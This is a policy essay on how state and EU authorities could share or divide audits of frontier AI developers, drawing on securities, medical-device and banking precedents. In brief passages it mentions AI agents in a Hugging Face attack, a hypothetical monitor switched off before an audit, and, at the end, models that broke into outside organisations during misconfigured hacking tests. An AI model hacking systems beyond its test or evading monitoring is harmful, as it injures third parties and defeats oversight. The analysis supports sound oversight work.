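Morrison Foerster explains that the federal-standard clauses in California, New York and Illinois follow the same basic procedure. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's rule or stricter. The developer declares that it will follow the federal standard. If it then breaks that standard, it also breaks state law, so the state can still enforce the standard.

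In California and New York, the clause covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents. In Illinois, it also covers the duties on catastrophic risk management and the independent audit. The clauses differ mainly because California and New York have no audit duty for a federal standard to replace.

California, like New York, came close to requiring outside evaluations. Its legislature added the requirement to its bill in July 2025 but later removed it, according to CSIS.

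No federal law requires these audits today, so Illinois has nothing to accept under its clause. The White House accord would not qualify, because the clause applies to requirements and the accord is voluntary. But the clause also mentions guidance documents, so a federal agency might be able to write a standard Illinois could accept without waiting for Congress, provided it was as strict as the state's.

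As Morrison Foerster describes them, none of the three clauses mentions another state's laws. If New York introduced its own annual audit next year, Illinois could not use its clause to accept that audit in place of the one it requires. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would also require outside audits, although CSIS does not consider it close to approval. If Michigan passed it without a clause on other states' audits, a developer could have to undergo two audits a year on nearly the same subject.

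The developer could still hire one auditor to do the fieldwork once and write a report for each state, much as an accountant may use the same ledgers for a company's accounts and its tax return. But the states have no legal way to treat one report as sufficient for both.

### Could the Illinois audit serve New York and the EU?

The answer depends on the duty. Suppose the developer uses one framework for both states and has the same models in scope everywhere.

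| Duty | Does the Illinois auditor check it? | Value to New York | Value to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | High where the two states' requirements match | Partial, because the EU covers more risks and can judge whether safeguards are adequate |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Yes, against the framework's promises | High if the promises are the same | Partial, for the same reason |
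| Make truthful statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Useful evidence for the attorney general | Useful background |
| Report incidents on time | No duty to | None, unless the contract adds it | None, unless the contract adds it |
| File ownership and contact details | No | None | Not relevant |
| Have outsiders evaluate a model | No | Limited, because New York asks developers only to describe their use of outsiders | None, because signatories of the EU's code need a separate evaluation unless an exception applies |

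New York's Department of Financial Services could use the report to decide which questions to ask. If the Illinois auditor had tested the developer's weight security thoroughly, the department might concentrate on incident reporting, which the auditor may never have examined.

The mismatch is larger for the EU. Its computing threshold is lower, so its rules cover models that the Illinois audit leaves out. They also cover societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation, that the American state laws do not. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a developer fully complies with Illinois law even if it falls well short of the EU's requirements.

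The AI Office may nevertheless see more of the Illinois audit than Illinois does. Illinois officials see only a redacted report, but the AI Office could probably use its power to demand documents to obtain the unredacted one, if it needed that to judge compliance.

A wider contract would make the report more useful to all three. South Korea's combined audits show how this can work. The auditor examines the requirements shared by MDSAP and Korean law only once, spends extra days on the Korean ones, and writes a separate report for each scheme. The schemes' timing initially conflicted, because their audit cycles differed and Korea wanted the auditor's report within 7 days while MDSAP allowed 45. Korea has since let manufacturers combine its periodic audit with an annual MDSAP visit. Auditors must now tell the manufacturer about failures within 7 days but have 45 days for the full report.

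An auditor could check the common parts of an AI developer's framework once, then add incident reporting for New York and adequacy of safeguards for the EU. The saving depends almost entirely on how much of the work is common. If *n* authorities each need an audit and *c* days of the work are the same for all of them, combining the audits saves (*n* − 1) × *c* days. If three audits would take 130 days each, a combined audit takes 190 days instead of 390 when 100 days are common to all, and 350 when only 20 are. Judging by the table, Illinois and New York seem closer to the first case and the EU to the second.

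These savings are mostly hypothetical for now, because only Illinois requires an audit. Money transmitters had too many examinations, and the states removed some by accepting one another's. New York has the opposite problem, because its AI law gives officials no clear way to check a developer on site. If it relied on another authority's audit, it would learn about places its own staff seldom or never reach, as the FDA does with foreign factories.

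The CSBS arrangement looks the easiest for the American states to adapt, because state regulators already know how to agree on a lead, form a team and accept its report while keeping their own powers. MDSAP would suit a later stage, when several countries require audits and can agree on who may carry them out. A DORA-style lead overseer needs a law that gives one authority power to act on behalf of the others, and no such law covers both the EU and the American states.

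### What if everyone relies on the same mistake?

When several authorities rely on one audit, any error in it affects them all. Separate audits give them several chances to find a serious problem. Suppose an auditor has a 70 per cent chance of finding a dangerous weakness in a developer's security. If three authorities rely on that auditor, there is a 30 per cent chance that all three will miss it. If each commissioned its own audit from an equally capable auditor, and the auditors' mistakes were unrelated, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

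That comparison makes separate audits look better than they would be, because three auditors who read the same documents and speak to the same approved staff will tend to miss the same things. It also assumes that each authority would carry out its own audit if it could not rely on another's. New York probably wouldn't, so relying on another authority's audit gives it a 70 per cent chance of hearing about the weakness, when it would otherwise have very little chance. Relying on another's audit is more dangerous for the AI Office, which has the power to investigate for itself but might choose not to because it already had a favourable report from Illinois.

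Medical device regulators deal with this risk partly by watching auditors at work, but Illinois has no equivalent. Regulators might be able to spot an unusually lenient auditor by comparing results across more than 7,000 device sites, but five AI developers are too few for that. They would learn more from sitting in on part of an AI audit than from statistics, though they would need the developer's agreement because the Illinois act gives outside officials no right to attend.

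Regulators can also rely on an audit more safely when the report reaches them without passing through the company. MDSAP does this through a shared platform, whereas Illinois gets its copy from the developer.

An authority that relies on someone else's audit still has to answer for its own decision. At the workshop where Ishibashi spoke, April Veoukas of the device company Abbott summarised the principle as regulators remaining "independent, responsible and accountable". An authority therefore has to decide beforehand when it would stop relying on the audit. South Korea uses its grades for this. AI auditors have no common grades, so an authority would have to name the events that would end its reliance, such as a material deviation from the framework or a refusal of access.

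When the FDA receives a complaint about a manufacturer, for example from a whistleblower, it can ask the auditing organisation to look into specific points. AI regulators could also adopt this safeguard. If an OpenAI engineer told New York that the company had switched a monitor off before an audit and back on for the visit, New York could pass the question to the Illinois auditor, who would have access to the records. Today, however, the auditor would have no duty to answer.

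## What must the written agreement between auditing bodies settle?

The Illinois auditor will have to answer New York's questions only if a law or contract requires it to. American stock exchanges have been able to divide oversight duties by written agreement since 1976, and their agreements are the most exact model to copy. Each agreement lists the rules one by one, names the body that will check compliance with each, and relieves the others of that duty.

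### How stock exchanges divide their examinations

A broker must join an exchange to trade on it directly, and many brokers join several. Each exchange is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body with a legal duty to police its members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers across the United States, is one too. Federal law requires each of these bodies to examine its members for compliance with the securities laws and with the body's own rules. A broker that belonged to FINRA and nine exchanges could have ten teams checking the same anti-money-laundering controls. Regulators call such a broker a "common member".

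In 1975, Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, release a body from part of this duty. The SEC uses two rules to do so. Under Rule 17d-1, the text of which is in eCFR's *Examination for compliance with applicable financial responsibility rules*, the SEC itself names one body to examine a common member's finances. Under Rule 17d-2, the bodies propose their own division of the other work:

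1. They compare their rulebooks and list the rules that are the same or nearly so.
2. They name the body that will examine brokers for compliance with those rules and punish violations.
3. They file the plan with the SEC, which invites comments.
4. If the SEC finds that the plan serves the public interest, it declares the plan effective.

From then on, eCFR's *Program for allocation of regulatory responsibility* relieves the other bodies of responsibility for the assigned work "to the extent of such allocation".

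The Texas Stock Exchange signed one of these plans with FINRA on 12 January 2026. The SEC had approved it by early March, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Plan for the Allocation of Regulatory Responsibilities*. The full text, in the SEC's *Program for Allocation of Regulatory Responsibilities Pursuant to Rule 17d-2* (2026), has 18 numbered paragraphs and an exhibit.

The exhibit pairs about fifty of the exchange's rules with the matching FINRA or federal rule. It lists the exchange's rule on money laundering next to FINRA's, for example. An exchange rule may go on the list only if FINRA could check it without developing any new standard, procedure or criterion. Footnotes divide the work where rules match only in part. For instance, FINRA checks whether brokers keep the records that federal law requires, and the exchange checks whether those records also satisfy its own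 rules. The exchange must send FINRA an updated list at least once a year, and FINRA has 30 days to confirm it.

The exchange remains responsible for everything else, including surveillance of trading on its own market. If FINRA comes across a violation of a rule that isn't on the list, it must tell the exchange, and the exchange must tell FINRA about any violation of a listed rule.

In paragraph 16, the two bodies ask the SEC to relieve the exchange of "any and all responsibilities with respect to matters allocated to FINRA". This removes the exchange's duty, but either body may still open its own investigation of a shared broker whenever it sees fit.

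The release is risky because neither body is liable to the other for mistakes, omissions or failing to do the work at all, unless it caused the loss by wilful misconduct. If FINRA examined brokers badly, the exchange would have no duty to examine them itself and no claim against FINRA. The main protection is the SEC, which must approve any change to the plan and may assign work that the plans leave to nobody. AI authorities have no body above them that could do this.

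### Choosing a lead among thirty bodies

Two parties can easily decide who does the work. A larger plan has 30 parties, FINRA and 29 exchanges, and covers rules on how brokers handle and report orders (SEC, *Program for Allocation of Regulatory Responsibilities Pursuant to Rule 17d-2*, 2026; the Texas plan has the same title). The SEC first approved the larger plan in 2010 and has since approved 11 amendments, several of them to admit new exchanges.

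FINRA leads on every shared broker that belongs to it. For most of the others, the lead is the exchange that already examines the broker's finances. The exchanges divide the remainder under a few principles that would suit AI developers too:

- A body can lead only on a broker that is its own member.
- The bodies share the brokers as equally as possible, and spread the most active ones among them.
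- A body that already leads on a broker under another plan should normally lead under this one.
- A majority of the bodies that share the broker decides, and the others have no vote.

If the broker leaves the body that leads its examinations, that body must promptly tell the others so that they can reassign the broker. Any exchange can still carry out "special or cause examinations", which are visits prompted by a particular suspicion.

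Suppose that California, New York, Illinois and the EU's AI Office shared five developers under these principles. Three of them would lead on one developer each and the fourth on two. This would divide the work fairly, but some developers would have a lead auditor with no right to enter their premises. For AI authorities, I would put legal powers ahead of equal shares, which suit bodies with similar powers.

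### What a memorandum leaves in place

Public authorities more often use a memorandum of understanding. This is usually a statement of intent that no court will enforce, and it leaves each signatory with all its existing duties. If two exchanges signed only a memorandum, each would still have to examine the firms that belong to both.

Few AI authorities have a legal duty to examine anyone, so the three states and the AI Office could agree now to leave an area to one body without neglecting a legally required examination. But if that body then did nothing, nobody would have broken the law, so the agreement itself has to create a duty to examine.

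An agreement between authorities could name the Illinois auditor but not bind it, because the auditor works for the developer. The auditor would have a real share of the work only if the developer put that share into the audit contract. A workable plan therefore needs both an agreement between the authorities and matching terms in the contract.

Rule 17d-2 has another provision worth copying, which lets an exchange that has given up part of its role in overseeing a broker tell the broker's customers how limited its responsibility now is. If New York left weight security to another body, it could publish a notice of this so that nobody mistook its silence on the subject for approval.

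### When do states need Congress's consent?

The US Constitution forbids a state from entering into "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. The Supreme Court reads this clause more narrowly than its literal wording, which would cover a memorandum between two states' AI offices. The Court's leading modern case on the clause concerned joint audits.

The Multistate Tax Commission works for states that want to tax companies operating across state borders. In its joint audits, a company shows its records once to the commission's auditors, who work out the results for each participating state. Each state then decides what to assess. The commission operates under a compact that took effect in 1967. Congress never approved the compact, although members introduced bills to do so.

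U.S. Steel and other companies facing these audits sued, arguing that the compact was invalid without Congress's consent. In *U.S. Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two. It held that states need consent when an agreement increases their power in a way that may encroach on federal supremacy, and that the tax compact did not do this. The compact gave member states no power they lacked on their own. They had delegated no sovereign power to the commission, because each was free to accept or reject its rules. Each could also leave at any time. The commission could ask courts in some member states to enforce its demands for records, but the Court reasoned that a state could have done the same itself.

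A joint AI audit team along the same lines would probably not need consent. California, New York and Illinois could plan visits together, send a mixed team and let each attorney general decide what to do with the report. A commission that could fine developers on behalf of all three states, or an agreement that no state could leave, would be much more likely to need consent.

A developer could still argue that frontier AI, unlike a sales tax, involves national security. It might even quote the National Governors Association, which proposed on 22 November 2026 that the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope, while states govern how people use AI in the fields the states already supervise, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Loss of control over a frontier model sounds like a risk the governors would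 leave to the federal government. But they were asking Congress to act, and until it does, states that only pool their existing powers have a fairly strong legal position.

Congress's consent would make the arrangement harder to displace, because courts treat a compact that Congress has approved as federal law.

Even if the Constitution allows the agreement, a state agency needs authority under its own state's law to share a report, spend money on another state's audit or accept another state's decision. Agencies in the Multistate Tax Compact had that authority because each member state's legislature enacted the compact.

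### Who would sign for California, New York and Illinois?

Officials of the three states have made joint statements about AI, but none divides work between state authorities. On 4 September 2026, the legislators behind the three frontier AI laws, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the AI companies would negotiate it and third parties would verify it, so the states would not be parties to it. Three weeks later, the attorneys general of 23 states, including these three, asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026). The attorneys general can evidently agree on a text quickly, but a letter to Congress does not commit anyone to provide staff or meet deadlines.

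An agreement would need more than three signatures, because New York alone has three bodies with a role. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, implements the RAISE Act, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new unit under the attorney general will lead enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*. In November the governor launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre is backed by $55 million in donations and capital.

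The centre could give New York the technical staff that a regulator of banks and insurers lacks, but it would still need developers' permission to see anything that isn't public. If DIGIT signed an agreement and the attorney general didn't, another state might send New York evidence of a violation that the attorney general, the office able to sue, had never agreed to keep confidential.

In California and Illinois, too, one agency receives the filings and the attorney general sues. An agreement among the three states would therefore need at least six signatories.

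### Agreements with foreign authorities

The best-known agreement between governments on testing AI models provided for joint work rather than a division of tasks. On 1 April 2024, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum under which their AI safety institutes would develop tests together, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. Later that year the institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

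Both institutes have since changed their names and priorities. A broader technology agreement of September 2025 also provided for them to cooperate, but the US government put it on hold that December. The status of the 2024 memorandum is now unclear, so it is more useful as a precedent for joint work than as a basis for an audit plan.

American states have less freedom to make agreements with foreign governments than with each other. The constitutional clause that restricts agreements between states also covers agreements with "a foreign Power", so a binding agreement between New York and the AI Office would also raise the question of whether Congress must consent, and the question would be more sensitive. States often sign non-binding memoranda with foreign governments, and New York could probably do the same.

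Confidentiality rules are a separate obstacle. Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Until New York has such an arrangement with the Commission, the AI Office could send it published conclusions but not the evidence behind them. A confidentiality arrangement is therefore a sensible first step, and it could be useful even if the AI Office and New York never divided any work.

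### The clauses

The table lists what an agreement on frontier AI audits should settle. A memorandum can organise powers the signatories already have, but cannot create new ones. The last column shows where this limit matters.

| Clause | Failure it prevents | Is a memorandum enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Areas and legal entities | Each body leaves a subsidiary to another | Yes, within each body's existing remit |
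| Lead body | Nobody reads all the reports | Yes for planning; legislation if the lead is to decide for others |
| Dates | Every team arrives in March | Yes, but the Illinois audit must remain yearly |
| Fallback duty | An area goes unchecked when its body runs short of staff | Only if the substitute already has the power; otherwise legislation |
| Release from a duty | Two bodies must repeat the same work by law | No: legislation |
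| Access | A team has an assignment and no way in | No: legislation or the developer's consent |
| Model weights and trade secrets | A thief finds them on an auditor's laptop | Yes, with matching terms in private auditors' contracts |
| Public records | A competitor obtains a report by asking a state for it | No: legislation |
| Sharing of findings | One body knows of a weakness that another is relying on | Partly: some statutes limit who may receive what |
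| Conflicts of interest | An assessor judges a company it hopes to work for | Yes for officials; contract or legislation for private auditors |
| Disagreement | The developer follows whichever report is milder | Yes |
| Urgent incidents | One authority hears of an attack days after another | Partly, for the same reason as sharing |
| Cost | One state pays for everybody and then gives up | Yes for each body's own costs; legislation for new charges on developers |
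| Amendment | The list of areas describes last year's models | Yes |
| Exit | A body leaves halfway through an audit | Yes |

### Areas, dates and the fallback duty

The list of areas should look like the Texas exhibit, with each state's provision next to its nearest equivalent elsewhere. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so these would be the natural first entries. Under FINRA's test, a New York duty belongs on the common list if the Illinois auditor could check it with the methods it already uses. The adequacy of safeguards under EU rules would fail the test, because the Illinois auditor has no method for judging it.

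The agreement should include a separate list of the developer's legal entities. A developer may train models in one company, sell them through a second and rent its data centres through a third. An auditor whose contract names only the first cannot insist on inspecting the other two.

The two clauses below are illustrative and do not come from any existing agreement. Annex A lists the areas, and Annex B lists the legal entities.

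> **Allocation (illustration).** Each year, the body named in column 2 of Annex A shall check the area in column 1 at every legal entity in Annex B. It shall begin by the date in column 3 and send its findings to all parties within 45 days of finishing its fieldwork. The lead body is responsible for any area that Annex A omits until the parties assign it.

> **Fallback (illustration).** If the assigned body has not begun within 30 days of that date, or tells the parties that it cannot finish, the body named in column 4 shall begin the work within a further 60 days. If that body lacks the legal power or access to do so, it shall tell the parties within 10 days, and the lead body shall publish a notice that nobody has checked the area.

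The last sentence of the allocation clause gives any unassigned areas to the lead body, because no equivalent of the SEC exists to assign them. Under the fallback clause, the substitute must begin no later than 90 days after an area's starting date, which is about a quarter of a yearly cycle. The public notice is the weakest part of the clause but also the most realistic. New York could not keep a promise to take over a test of weight security if the developer refused to let its staff in. A notice would at least show the public and the legislature where an auditing body needed a power it lacked.

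### Access, secrets and public records

An agreement between authorities does not give any of them the right to enter a developer's offices. Developers may consent to access, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with assessors they invited. The agreement should then require the same minimum access from each developer, including interviews and logs. Without a common minimum, a report on one company would rest on better evidence than a report on another.

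Auditors rarely need a copy of the model weights, because they can run their tests on the developer's computers and take away only the results. The agreement should forbid every party to remove weights, name the people who may handle other trade secrets, and require anyone who loses protected material to report it within a day. Each additional body that holds a copy of a security report is another place someone could steal it from, which is an argument for having fewer auditors.

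Public-records laws are harder to manage, because two agencies cannot agree to set aside a statute that gives citizens a right to documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York exempts the incident reports that developers file under the RAISE Act. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports. New York's exemption may not protect an Illinois audit report in New York's files. A general exemption for trade secrets might cover some of the report, but a developer's lawyers would want more certainty before they agreed to the transfer. Each legislature could solve this by adding a sentence that extends its exemption to confidential material from other authorities.

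Under the exchanges' plans, the parties also keep what they share confidential and declare that sharing a document does not waive any legal privilege to withhold it from outsiders. AI authorities should copy this wording, although a court might not consider itself bound by a declaration between two agencies.

### Sharing findings and dealing with emergencies

The exchanges' agreements require broad sharing of information. FINRA must give the Texas exchange all the information it obtains in the work it took over, and the exchange must pass on customer complaints about matters that FINRA now handles. Under the larger plan, bodies also make their staff available as witnesses. A similar agreement for AI would require each body to pass on whistleblowers' complaints and to show the other authorities both its findings and the working papers behind them.

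Illinois cannot go that far today, because of its rules on redaction and on who may receive incident reports. New York may have more freedom. Narayan thinks New York can share safety reports under existing law, and stresses the reports about models that developers use internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so an authority that watched only public products would have had little warning.

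DIGIT might also be able to require developers to send it the unredacted Illinois audit report, since it can create new transparency requirements by regulation (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A developer could well challenge such a rule in court.

Emergencies need a faster channel than routine reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an attack and California gives them 15 days, so a developer that used all the time allowed would tell California 12 days after New York. If the agreement required the first authority notified to alert the others within 24 hours, California would know by the fourth day. New York seems the best body to send that alert, given its short deadline and Narayan's view of its powers.

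The same clause should specify who speaks to the developer, so that during an attack the developer's security team does not have to explain the same logs to five authorities. One authority could ask the questions for the first few days and circulate the answers, and any other could still step in if it thought the questions were not tough enough.

### Conflicts of interest and disagreement

Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and they change employers often. *Trust but Verify*, the report Ziosi co-wrote on California's law, had one author who joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another who has since gone to Anthropic, and an adviser who has since gone to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but if the agreement ignored them, an official would soon be examining a former employer or a likely future one.

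The parties should disclose their staff's recent employers and set a waiting period before anyone audits a former employer. They should also keep an assessor from checking its own earlier work. If METR has assessed OpenAI's monitoring on OpenAI's behalf, a state that wants a second opinion should ask another assessor. Before it receives an assignment, the Binghamton centre should disclose whether any of its donors has a stake in a developer.

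The exchanges' plans settle only disputes about the agreement itself, such as whether a body has done its share. These disputes go to arbitration, though under the larger plan senior managers try to resolve them first. The Texas plan requires both sides to carry on with their work in the meantime. That rule is the one to copy, because a dispute over who examines incident reporting could otherwise leave it unexamined for a year. State agencies might need their legislatures' permission to accept binding arbitration.

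Arbitration is a poor way to decide whether a model is dangerous. If the AI Office and the Illinois auditor reach different verdicts, each should publish its own, and they should jointly publish a short note on whether they disagree about the facts or the standard.

### Cost, amendment and exit

FINRA charges the Texas exchange nothing for its work. To start charging, it must give 90 days' notice, and the exchange may then end the plan. The larger plan forbids charges between the parties altogether. Working without charges is practical when every body does some of the examining or has another way to pay for it. California's law has no fee for developers, whereas Illinois and New York charge them for the cost of oversight. If Illinois and New York did the examining and California read the reports, developers might object to paying for a third state's supervision, and Illinois might question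 why it should do the work. California could contribute staff instead of money.

The list of areas will go out of date quickly. The exchanges review theirs once a year, or sooner if a rule changes. An AI agreement should also require a review when a developer reorganises its companies or starts to use a new kind of model internally. Minor updates shouldn't need every party's signature. Under the larger exchange plan, the bodies that lead on shared brokers can admit a new exchange on their own if it takes on no examining duties, while other amendments need every party's agreement. The SEC must still approve all amendments except changes to the list of which body leads on which broker.

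A party needs the SEC's approval to leave either plan, and must give 180 days' notice under the larger plan and a year's notice under the Texas plan. A year suits annual audits better because the departing body would complete one more round. If a body gave 180 days' notice at the start of July, it would leave by the end of December, and its successor would have half a year to hire specialists for an audit due in January. A body's promise of confidentiality should continue after it leaves.

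The most likely reason for an exit is a federal law, and some state officials would welcome one. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that Pritzker wants Congress to build on what the states have done without overriding it, and that Didech would prefer a strong federal law to 50 different ones. If Congress took over, a state might lose its powers on the day the law took effect, with an audit half finished. The agreement should name the body that would receive the working papers, and require the developer to consent to the transfer at the start, while it still wants something in return.

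## How do coverage gaps and duplicated audits arise?

An agreement between auditing bodies can only prevent the failures its drafters foresee. Official records of two financial frauds show in detail how divided supervision fails. At the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), regulators in several countries each supervised part of the bank, and none supervised all of it. At Bernard Madoff's firm, two offices of the same American regulator ran nearly identical examinations at the same time, and neither discovered that his trades were fictitious.

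### A bank that nobody supervised as a whole

BCCI collapsed in July 1991 after years of fraud, with depositors in more than 60 countries, according to the Commons debate in Hansard (1992). A Luxembourg holding company owned its two main banks, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands. *The Regulators*, part of the US Senate report on BCCI by Senators Kerry and Brown, quotes William Taylor, the head of the Federal Reserve's banking supervision staff. He testified that neither the holding company nor the Luxembourg bank did any banking business in Luxembourg, and that BCCI seemed to manage most of its global business from London. Luxembourg was therefore legally the home supervisor but had very little activity to supervise. The senators concluded that BCCI's founders had built it this way to avoid regulation.

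The auditors divided the group along similar lines. Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank, and the firm that is now Ernst & Young audited the holding company and the Luxembourg bank. According to Wikipedia's *Bank of Credit and Commerce International*, neither firm audited certain affiliates, including ICIC and KIFCO. If the Cayman bank sold one of these affiliates a large loan that nobody was repaying before the end of the year, Price Waterhouse would find cash in the accounts where the bad loan had been. In a French joint audit, both firms would have had to understand the whole group and sign one opinion on it.

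In 1987, under pressure from the British and Luxembourg regulators, BCCI moved to a single auditor, Price Waterhouse. This closed the gap between the two audit firms, but BCCI stayed open for another four years, partly because too many people were relying on the auditors. BCCI's chief financial officer in London testified that he could not see the branches' loan files and relied on the outside auditors to check them. The Bank of England, which could not delegate its duty to supervise, also relied on them "to an excessive extent", according to the official British inquiry as quoted in The Independent. Price Waterhouse maintained that BCCI had completely deceived it until the spring of 1990. These witnesses had strong reasons to shift the blame, but their accounts fit together, with the regulator relying on an auditor that trusted the bank.

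Lord Justice Bingham led that inquiry and published its report, *Inquiry into the Supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International* (1992). He did not judge the foreign authorities, BCCI's directors or its auditors, as the government told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1992), so his report is much better evidence on the Bank of England than on the others.

In 1988, supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland formed a college to coordinate their oversight of BCCI. It first met that July, and Hong Kong joined a year later. The college wanted BCCI to adopt a more coherent structure that would be easier to supervise, but had no legal power to make it reorganise. Each member was still responsible only for its own part of the group. Members could share what they knew about those parts at meetings, but nobody had the job of examining the rest of the group.

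By 1990, the Bank of England's failure to act on BCCI was a bigger problem than missing information. Between January and April, Price Waterhouse told the Bank's head of banking supervision about concerns from its latest audit, according to The Independent's summary of Bingham's findings. Bingham also found that the Bank had "considerably exaggerated the conditions to be met before it can act". The Independent reported that a US Senate subcommittee blamed the Bank and Price Waterhouse for an arrangement with Abu Dhabi in April 1990 that let the fraud run for another 15 months. A better division of work would have exposed BCCI sooner but could not have made the Bank of England close it.

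### What the banking supervisors changed

The Basle (now Basel) Committee brings together bank supervisors from the main financial centres. It had published principles for dividing the supervision of international banks in 1975 and revised them in 1983, so BCCI did much of its business while a division of responsibilities existed on paper. The principles were only recommendations. In the Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992), its members turned some of them into standards that they expected one another to meet:

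1. A home authority must be able to supervise the whole group. It must receive information on the group's worldwide business, confirm that the information is reliable, and be able to block company structures that hinder supervision.
2. Before a bank opens in a new country, the home authority and the host authority must both agree.
3. Each authority must be able to gather information from its own banks' offices in the other's country.
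4. If a home authority falls short, the host can keep the bank out or restrict it. A host that lets the bank in anyway must supervise the local business itself.

The Committee also requires both authorities to consider, before they consent, whether the standard division of responsibilities suits the bank in question. An authority that does nothing accepts that division, so it cannot later claim that it thought someone else was responsible.

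The 1992 standards did not work smoothly at first. *The Supervision* (Basle Committee, 1996) sets out a working group's 29 recommendations for overcoming obstacles to applying them. The Committee has since replaced the 1992 document, but supervision of the whole banking group remains one of its core principles.

No frontier developer has a home authority that would meet the first standard. OpenAI's home state, California, cannot inspect it. Under the fourth standard, the EU would have to keep OpenAI out, restrict it or supervise its European business itself. The AI Office comes closest to supervising the European business. However, a foreign bank's local office has its own loans and deposits that a supervisor can examine, whereas OpenAI trains and secures the model it sells in Europe mostly in America. The AI Office can demand access to the model, but checking its training and security from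 Brussels would be much harder.

### Two examinations of the same firm

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying clients with other clients' money and inventing the trades on their statements. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) reports that the SEC received six substantive complaints about his business between 1992 and 2008. Kotz, who was the SEC's inspector general, hired outside experts to review the examiners' files.

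Two of the complaints led to examinations by separate offices. The table draws on the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). Front-running means trading for oneself just before a customer's large order moves the price. Cherry-picking means giving the profitable trades to favoured accounts.

| | Washington | New York |
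|---|---|---|
| Complaint | From a hedge fund manager, May 2003 | Emails found at another firm, 2004 |
| Delay before the examination | More than 6 months | 8 months |
| Subject | Front-running | Front-running and cherry-picking |
| Madoff's clients contacted? | No | No |
| Trading records from the market's own record keepers? | Letter drafted but never sent | Never requested |
| End of the examination | No closing memorandum | Closed with questions unresolved |

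Both complaints raised doubts about whether Madoff was making the trades he claimed. The Washington team chose to investigate front-running because that was its area of expertise, and neither office brought in the colleagues who normally checked investment returns and verified who held the assets.

The Washington team had not entered its examination of Madoff in the SEC's tracking system, so the New York office, which was also examining him, didn't know about it. Madoff was apparently the only person who knew about both examinations until 26 May 2005, when a New York examiner emailed Washington to ask about his claim that he had already discussed his hedge fund business with officials there. Washington replied twenty minutes later that it had an open examination of Madoff on the same issue (Nee, Swanson and McCarthy 2005, *RE: Bernard Madoff Investment Securities*).

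The SEC's Washington office sent its papers to the New York office on 9 June without a status report or a list of open questions. The SEC Office of Inspector General called the duplicated work an embarrassment and "a waste of Commission resources".

Neither team checked Madoff's trades against independent records, and that mattered more than the wasted effort. Kotz's experts took 14 of the stocks that Madoff claimed to have traded for one fund manager over four trading days in March 2005 and compared the client's statements with the market's records. For every stock on every day, the statements showed more trading for that one client than Madoff's whole firm had done. The experts had the advantage of knowing they were looking for a fraud, but the letter that the Washington examiners drafted would have asked for much the same records. According to Kotz, the examiners said they had not sent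 it because the data would take too long to review.

The SEC's enforcement staff later made the same omission. In 2006, Madoff gave them his account number at the industry's clearing house, and they never called to check it. The scheme ran for another two and a half years, according to Lincoln Daily News (2009). By Kotz's count, the SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's advisory business without once verifying his trading through an independent party. In the earliest of these, in 1992, staff looked at records from the securities depository, but they got them from Madoff.

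### Why repeated work leaves gaps

The Madoff examinations were both duplicated and incomplete because the two teams had similar training, worked from similar complaints, and each chose its subject without knowing what the other had chosen.

Suppose an audit has ten subjects, and two bodies each have time for four. If they plan together, they cover eight subjects and leave two unchecked. If each picks four at random, they leave 3.6 unchecked on average, because each subject has a 0.6 × 0.6 chance of being skipped by both. If both pick the same four, they leave six unchecked. They do eight checks in all three cases, so the number of checks doesn't show how many subjects were covered.

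AI auditors who choose what to audit are likely to leave more gaps and duplicate more work than if they chose at random. Tests of a model's hacking skills and knowledge of biological weapons are relatively well developed, and a frightening result gets attention, so several bodies will want to run them. Fewer will volunteer to check whether a developer's subsidiaries follow its security policy.

Developers will complain about duplication because answering four requests for the same logs takes time. They have much less reason to point out a subject that no auditor has asked about. Authorities that change their plan only in response to complaints will therefore tend to cut repeated work and leave the gaps unfilled.

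### One contractor and four developers

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that models from several frontier developers had broken into outside organisations during security tests. All the tests involved Irregular, an Israeli contractor with about 45 employees that measures how well AI models can hack. Irregular tells each model that it is in a safe environment, often one without internet access. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular set up some of these tests wrongly, so the models could reach the internet. These incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face in July.

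Anthropic's incidents dated back as far as April. The company discovered them in late July, when it reviewed its cybersecurity tests after the Hugging Face attack, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, told them that Anthropic found the hacks because it started looking for them.

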